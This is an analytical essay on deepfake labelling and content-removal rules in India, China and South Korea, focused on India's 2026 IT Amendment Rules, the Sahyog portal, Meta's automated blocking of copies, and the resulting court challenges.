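China's broadcasting regulator has acted separately against AI remakes of classic works. In December 2024 it told video platforms to clean up clips that put gunfights into *Empresses in the Palace*, a popular costume drama, or turned the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* into a martial arts film. It said the clips betrayed the spirit of the originals and might infringe copyright. On 1 January 2026 it began a month-long campaign covering remakes of the great classical novels and of stories about history, the revolution and heroes. Viewers are unlikely to mistake a kung fu version of a novel for a historical record, and a label would not address the regulator's complaint that the remakes are disrespectful.

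### One absurd confession under three laws

Suppose a comedian uses an AI service to make a lifelike video of the head of government confessing that a parrot has been choosing the cabinet, then posts it on a large social network.

| | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the video need a visible label? | Yes, from the tool, and the comedian must declare it | Yes, on the network at least | Yes, from the tool; the comedian has no duty |
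| Is there an allowance for satire or art? | None in the labelling measures | None | Flexible placement for art; satire is outside the ban on false information |
| Does a label protect the comedian? | Hardly | Probably | Partly |

In India, the comedian's video could meet the definition even if nobody would believe the confession, because the prime minister's face and voice could look and sound real enough. The absurdity helps the comedian more under Rule 3(3), since a video about a parrot is much less likely to deceive people than one about a bribe. The video should be lawful with a prominent label. A cautious network may still remove it, because the rules protect removal more clearly than they protect parody.

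The comedian has the strongest defence in South Korea, but the Yoon case shows why it may not be enough. The president's party could still file a defamation complaint, and a broadcaster could complain about copyright if the video borrowed its studio graphics. In the 90 days before a vote, the election ban could apply if the video counted as campaigning, even if it was labelled. The comedian would probably win most of these disputes, but his home might be searched first and the process might take a year.

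In China, a video mocking the premier would probably be stopped before labelling mattered. An AI service is likely to refuse a request to make him look foolish, and a network that left the video online could be fined under the Cybersecurity Law for forbidden content. A correct label wouldn't protect the video and would make it easier to find.

India could improve the comedian's position without amending its rules. MeitY could add to its published answers that a realistic parody with a prominent label is not "likely to deceive" merely because it shows a real politician. Platform staff could then cite that answer when a minister's office called.

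## Do fast removals and automated filters take down lawful speech?

In February 2026, together with its labelling rules, MeitY gave platforms in India three hours to remove a post after a written notice from a senior official. It also required large platforms to block copies of removed posts automatically. Both requirements apply to ordinary photographs and news reports as well as to AI-made media. Platforms have almost certainly removed lawful speech as a result, including political posts that Meta later restored, but nobody outside the government and the platforms can tell how much.

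### What came with the labelling rules

The IT Amendment Rules, 2026 made five changes that have little to do with telling viewers how a video was made.

| Change | What triggers it | Content covered |
|---|---|---|
| Removal within three hours, formerly 36 | A court order or a written government notice | Anything unlawful |
| Removal within two hours, formerly 24 | A complaint from the person affected or someone acting for them | Nudity, sexual acts and impersonation, including morphed images |
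| Screening for forbidden material | Use of a service that helps people make or share SGI | SGI only |
| Automatic blocking of copies, under Rule 4(4) | An earlier removal after an order or notice | Anything "exactly identical" |
| Disclosure of a user's identity | A complaint from a victim | SGI that breaks the rules |

India's public draft of October 2025 did not include the takedown rules. It covered labels, hidden marks and users' declarations, so commenters had no reason to discuss takedowns. CCIA objected that the deadlines had not been in the draft, and the same objection applies to the other takedown rules.

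The two-hour rule is the easiest to defend. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online should not have to wait a day for its removal, and a reviewer can usually recognise such a picture at a glance. Impersonation is harder to judge. If a politician's aide complains that a comedian's lifelike video impersonates the politician, the reviewer has two hours to decide whether it is fraud or a joke.

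Screening is even harder for software. A detector that spotted every AI-made clip still could not pick out all the forbidden ones, because nothing in the file shows whether the person in it consented.

Identity disclosure could help a victim sue an anonymous abuser. The provision requires platforms to follow applicable law, but it does not require a court to decide first that the user did anything wrong. A minister embarrassed by a parody could also claim to be a victim. WITNESS proposes that a court should authorise each disclosure. This would delay genuine victims a little, which seems justified to protect anonymous critics.

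### The government's case for speed

The government's main argument is that fakes spread faster than the old procedure could stop them. MeitY's explanatory note to the October draft cited viral deepfakes and their use in fraud, election manipulation and attacks on reputations.

The argument for the shorter deadline has merit. A clip that gains 10,000 views an hour gets at most 30,000 more after a notice under the new three-hour deadline, compared with 360,000 under the old 36-hour one. If the clip uses a cloned voice to announce that a bank has failed, those extra views could cause a run on the bank.

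The three-hour removal deadline starts when the platform receives a notice, so cutting it from 36 hours helps much less if the police take four days to notice a fake. The deadline also covers old posts that hardly anyone still reads. A narrower rule could have applied the three-hour limit only to content that is spreading quickly and kept the 36-hour limit for everything else.

Faster removal also makes it less likely that anyone checks the notice. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) reports concerns that Meta may be relying on automated blocking to meet the deadline. A large company could probably still have staff read the notices, since officials flagged about 1,950 web addresses a day across all platforms between March and July. A small forum whose only lawyer is unavailable can't check the notice in time, so it will delete the post to keep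 its safe harbour.

### Sahyog and the two routes to removal

Most of those notices come through Sahyog (Hindi for "cooperation"), an online portal that delivers officials' removal notices to platforms. The controversy over Sahyog involves the two main legal ways Indian officials can get a post removed, which Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) describes as having very different levels of transparency.

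Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government block content on limited grounds such as sovereignty and public order. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2015. In the opinion piece *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, Sinha (2026) stresses that the court did so because the law required reasoned written orders and a chance for the speaker to be heard. But the government keeps these orders confidential, so this route is not very transparent either.

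The Sahyog portal uses the other route, Section 79(3)(b), under which a platform loses safe harbour if it leaves unlawful material up after an official notice. According to Sinha, the government in 2023 authorised central and state agencies, including the police, to send such notices over content that breaks any Indian statute. It launched the portal in 2024. A notice is not formally a blocking order, and a platform may ignore it and defend the post in court, but few have any reason to do so.

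Officials used the Sahyog portal to flag nearly 300,000 web addresses from March to July 2026, and state governments accounted for over 82 per cent of them, Business Today reports. Opposition parties run some of the states. Business Today's source, the government's fact-checking service, says Meta has about 600 million users in India, which makes one flagged address for every 2,000 users. This small ratio does not show how many notices were justified. *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) reports that a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and that only one Delhi police station replied to similar questions.

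The social network X challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court and lost in September 2025. X argues that Section 79(3)(b) does not empower officers to issue blocking orders, and that they must use Section 69A, which has safeguards. Justice M. Nagaprasanna disagreed, saying that social media could not be left in a state of "anarchic freedom". He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on a right to free speech that the constitution gives to citizens.

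X's reading of the statute seems better, if only because of the statute's structure. Section 79(3)(b) describes when a platform loses a defence, and Section 69A would be nearly pointless if any authorised officer could get the same result without a hearing. The government can reply that a platform has to learn of unlawful content somehow, and that the Supreme Court accepted a government notice as one way. The citizenship argument, at least, does not work against Indian users, and several have since gone to court.

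### One notice, millions of copies

Rule 4(4) now requires large platforms to use automated tools against copies of removed content. Before 2026, they only had to "endeavour" to do so. According to *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026), a single takedown order therefore sets off an automated sweep for copies.

Meta restricted 41,357 items in India under local law in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it restricted 5.44 million, more than 130 times as many, although the new rule applied for only a little over four of those months. Removals were already rising before the rule. Meta took down three times as much on government orders in the first half of 2025 as in the first half of 2023, according to Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026). Meta usually hides a restricted post only from people browsing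 in India.

Meta's report *India* lists over 22,000 items that the company restricted in the second half of 2025 under court orders about generative AI content on local politicians. They made up more than half of everything it restricted in the country in that period, months before India had a labelling rule. Meta does not say how many were deceptive and how many were mockery.

Sinha reports that the company attributes the 2026 surge to automated detection of "100% identical copies" rather than to more government orders. The company also calls the system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining.

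Even a filter that matched copies perfectly would catch lawful speech, because the same clip can be lawful in one post and unlawful in another. If the police had Meta remove a deepfake of a chief minister taking a bribe, the filter would also catch a fact-checker's unaltered repost with a caption explaining that the clip is fake. If an unlawful post used a common, genuine portrait of a politician and the system stored the portrait's fingerprint, it could hide every harmless post with the same picture.

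A mistaken notice also does more damage now, because the platform automatically removes copies of the content. It is unclear what happens to those copies if a court later sets the notice aside.

Meta could review more of its restrictions than it seems to. If nearly all the 5.44 million restrictions came after 20 February, Meta made about 41,500 a day. At a minute each, reviewing every one would take about 87 people working eight-hour days, and reviewing one in ten would take nine.

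### The complaint about Rahul Gandhi's name

The Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, says Meta's system goes well beyond copies. Manu Jain, who runs its social media, petitioned the Delhi High Court on 25 November 2026 to strike down Rule 4(4), naming Meta, MeitY and the home ministry.

Jha, in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*, lists the posts that Meta blocked in India between 29 September and 23 November. They include a wedding invitation to Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the Lok Sabha, birthday wishes between party workers, tributes to a former prime minister, and a post about a lecture Gandhi gave at the University of Chicago. Meta blocked and restored the Chicago post on the same day, but it blocked some others months after publication. According to the petition, the posts have Gandhi's name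 or photograph in common, and Meta's system treats these as keywords.

The list is strong evidence that something went wrong, but weaker evidence of the cause. A keyword filter that hid every mention of the opposition leader would catch far more than a handful of party posts, and somebody would presumably have noticed within hours. Shared pictures could explain some of the blocks, but they would not easily explain the blocked photographs of individual party workers standing beside Gandhi, which should differ from one another. Meta could settle the matter by telling the court which earlier removal each post matched.

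At a hearing on 3 December, Meta argued that Jain should first have used the complaints procedure in the IT Rules, and that a challenge to the law is a matter between him and the government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). Jain's lead counsel was unavailable, and the court listed the case for 18 January 2027. It has not yet made a finding on the keyword allegation or on the rule.

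The party has an interest in portraying Meta as serving the government, and its complaint doesn't show how often the system affects other parties. Meta also briefly removed a reel of Prime Minister Modi's in 2026, but the consequences were different. In August a parliamentary committee warned that Meta could lose its safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for that removal, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Courts, not committees, decide whether a platform has safe harbour, but the threat gives Meta a reason to take more care over some people's posts than over others'.

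Several complaints come from people with no party role. LiveLaw, a legal news site, lost two Instagram reels reporting on Supreme Court proceedings. Sinha adds that Instagram restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) describes the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement named after a remark by the chief justice about unemployed young people. Its Instagram account, with 24.8 million followers, became temporarily unavailable in India after a protest on 20 July. The movement's founder blamed Modi. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) objected when a video about land earmarked for a data centre disappeared (*Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*).

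### What the courts have decided

The table gives the main cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Complaint | Status |
|---|---|---|
| X and DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, Karnataka High Court | Officers may not order removals under Section 79(3)(b) | X lost in September 2025; Supreme Court stayed both appeals on 22 July 2026 |
| Kunal Kamra and Haresh Jagtiani, Bombay High Court | The court should shut down Sahyog and strike down the amended Rule 3(1)(d) | Adjourned indefinitely on 11 September |
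| Haryana 24 News Network, Punjab and Haryana High Court | Police had its Facebook page blocked without telling it | Won on 5 October |
| LiveLaw, Delhi High Court | Meta should restore two reels; Rule 4(4) is unconstitutional | Court asked for replies on 19 November |
| Youth Congress, Delhi High Court | Meta blocked lawful posts; Rule 4(4) is unconstitutional | Next hearing on 18 January 2027 |

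Kamra's petition in the Bombay High Court is on hold but has not been rejected. He and Jagtiani, a senior advocate, filed their cases in February, and in July the court told the government to answer by the 29th, according to PTI's *Bombay HC Seeks Centre's Reply on Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal* (2026). A week before that date, the Supreme Court stayed the Bombay and Karnataka cases at the request of the government, which wants to move all four cases to the Supreme Court, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay court then adjourned because of the stay, as Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports.

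A single ruling for the whole country makes sense, since a portal that is legal in Bengaluru and illegal in Mumbai would be unworkable. But the stay favours the government, because Sahyog keeps running while no court hears the arguments against it. There appears to have been no decision on the transfer by early December.

The clearest win for users came in a Punjab and Haryana High Court case over the Facebook page of Haryana 24 News Network. On 21 August 2026 a police superintendent had Meta block the page. The police said a director of the network, who was facing an extortion case, had used the page to intimidate the victim. The network said it had received neither a warning nor a copy of the notice.

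Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya set the notice aside. He found that the rules require an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general, which is above the superintendent's rank, and he called the superintendent's conduct "sheer highhandedness". Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that he also read a duty to notify the user into the IT Rules. The rules do not mention this duty, but he held that natural justice requires officials to send the user a copy when they send the notice to the platform. Mehta's *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders* adds that the judge ordered the page restored within 24 hours.

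The case did not involve AI, and the judge did not rule that everything on the page was lawful. The case matters because it exposed a breach that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The rank requirement was meant to stop junior officers from acting alone, and an owner who never sees the notice cannot find out that one did. Notifying users will not keep their posts online, however, because they receive the notice at the same time as the platform, which has only three hours to comply. Other high courts do not have to follow the ruling.

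Police in Kerala had Facebook block the whole account of the journalist N. Madhavan Kutty. The Kerala High Court let him use it again, on the grounds that a few objectionable posts don't justify blocking an entire account (Jennath, 2026, *Entire Social Media Account Can't Be Blocked For Few Objectionable Posts*). Blocking an account also blocks the lawful posts on it and anything its owner might have posted later.

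Users who do not know why a post vanished struggle even to work out whom to sue. Jha reports in *Instagram account block by Meta has to be challenged* that the Delhi High Court held in October that a user cannot bring a constitutional petition against Meta over a blocked Instagram account, because Instagram performs no public function. The user has to file an ordinary civil suit instead, which can take years. The government's appeal committee is cheaper but not necessarily quick. Jha reports in *Delhi High Court asks Centre to decide SFI's plea* that the Students' Federation of India appealed on 12 August over its blocked Instagram account and still had no decision when it went to court in September. That weakens Meta's argument that the Youth Congress should have complained first. In the Haryana case the judge rejected a similar argument because the company that was supposed to complain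 had never seen the notice.

### How China and South Korea remove content

Chinese platforms act without waiting for a notice because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators that discover forbidden content to stop it spreading at once, keep a record and report it. The law sets no limit in hours because the duty begins on discovery. Platforms therefore filter posts before and after publication, and the categories they filter are much broader than India's.

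China has little need for a rule on disclosing a user's identity to a complainant, because users already register with their real identities. Since 2023, large platforms have also displayed the real names of people with more than 500,000 followers who post about topics such as politics and finance. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional, so a case like Kamra's could not succeed there. Indian users have lost posts without explanation, but they can challenge the government's rules in court.

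South Korea has several removal systems, and most are slower. The standards commission took three months to act on the Yoon video, and the election commission also depends on platforms answering its requests. Under the Network Act, someone who says a post defames them can ask the platform to remove it. If the platform cannot tell whether the claim is right, it may hide the post for up to 30 days. This can hide lawful criticism too, but it is temporary and applies to one post.

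Since December 2021, South Korea has also required large services to filter out copies of illegal sexual footage by comparing uploaded videos with fingerprints of footage that the standards commission has reviewed. Users complained about surveillance when this began, but the filter covers only one kind of material, which is unlawful whoever posts it and whatever the caption. India's filter covers anything that an authorised official has had removed under any statute, including material whose lawfulness depends on context.

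The duties South Korea gave large platforms in July 2026 work more like India's, although the exemption for satire and KISO's reviews of difficult cases soften them.

### Harm from labels and harm from removals

None of the five cases in the table concerns an AI label. The Youth Congress posts were ordinary photographs and greetings, LiveLaw was reporting the news, and the police objected to what Haryana 24 published rather than how it was produced. Meta would still have to hide those posts if MeitY repealed every labelling duty, and MeitY could repeal Rule 4(4) and restore the 36-hour limit without ending the labels on synthetic videos.

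A wrong label is also easier to correct than a wrong removal. The label makes viewers doubt a genuine video, and its maker may lose some of her audience. But the video stays up, so she can show the original footage and her followers can argue about it. Removal takes down the evidence along with the speech, and an owner who has no copy of the notice does not know what to dispute.

A government can require labels without giving the police a removal portal, so the two policies should therefore be judged separately, even though their rules share a date. Meta's 5.44 million restrictions should not be attributed to labelling, and the harmlessness of a caption does not justify the removal powers. Labelling has its own drawbacks for satire and privacy.

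Labelling and removal overlap in Rule 3(3). When a network's software flags a realistic clip of a politician, staff must decide whether to label it or block it. Blocking is safer for the network, so when staff are unsure, they block clips that the labelling system has flagged.

MeitY could better protect lawful speech without giving up fast action against the worst material. It could keep the two-hour limit for sexual images and confine automated filtering under Rule 4(4) to sexual images, child abuse material and files that a court has found unlawful in any context. It could write the Haryana ruling's notification duty into the rules and set a deadline for platforms to restore posts they blocked by mistake; the Haryana judge thought 24 hours was enough. It could also let platforms label a doubtful clip "suspected" AI, as China does, so that staff who cannot tell within two hours have an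 alternative to deleting it.
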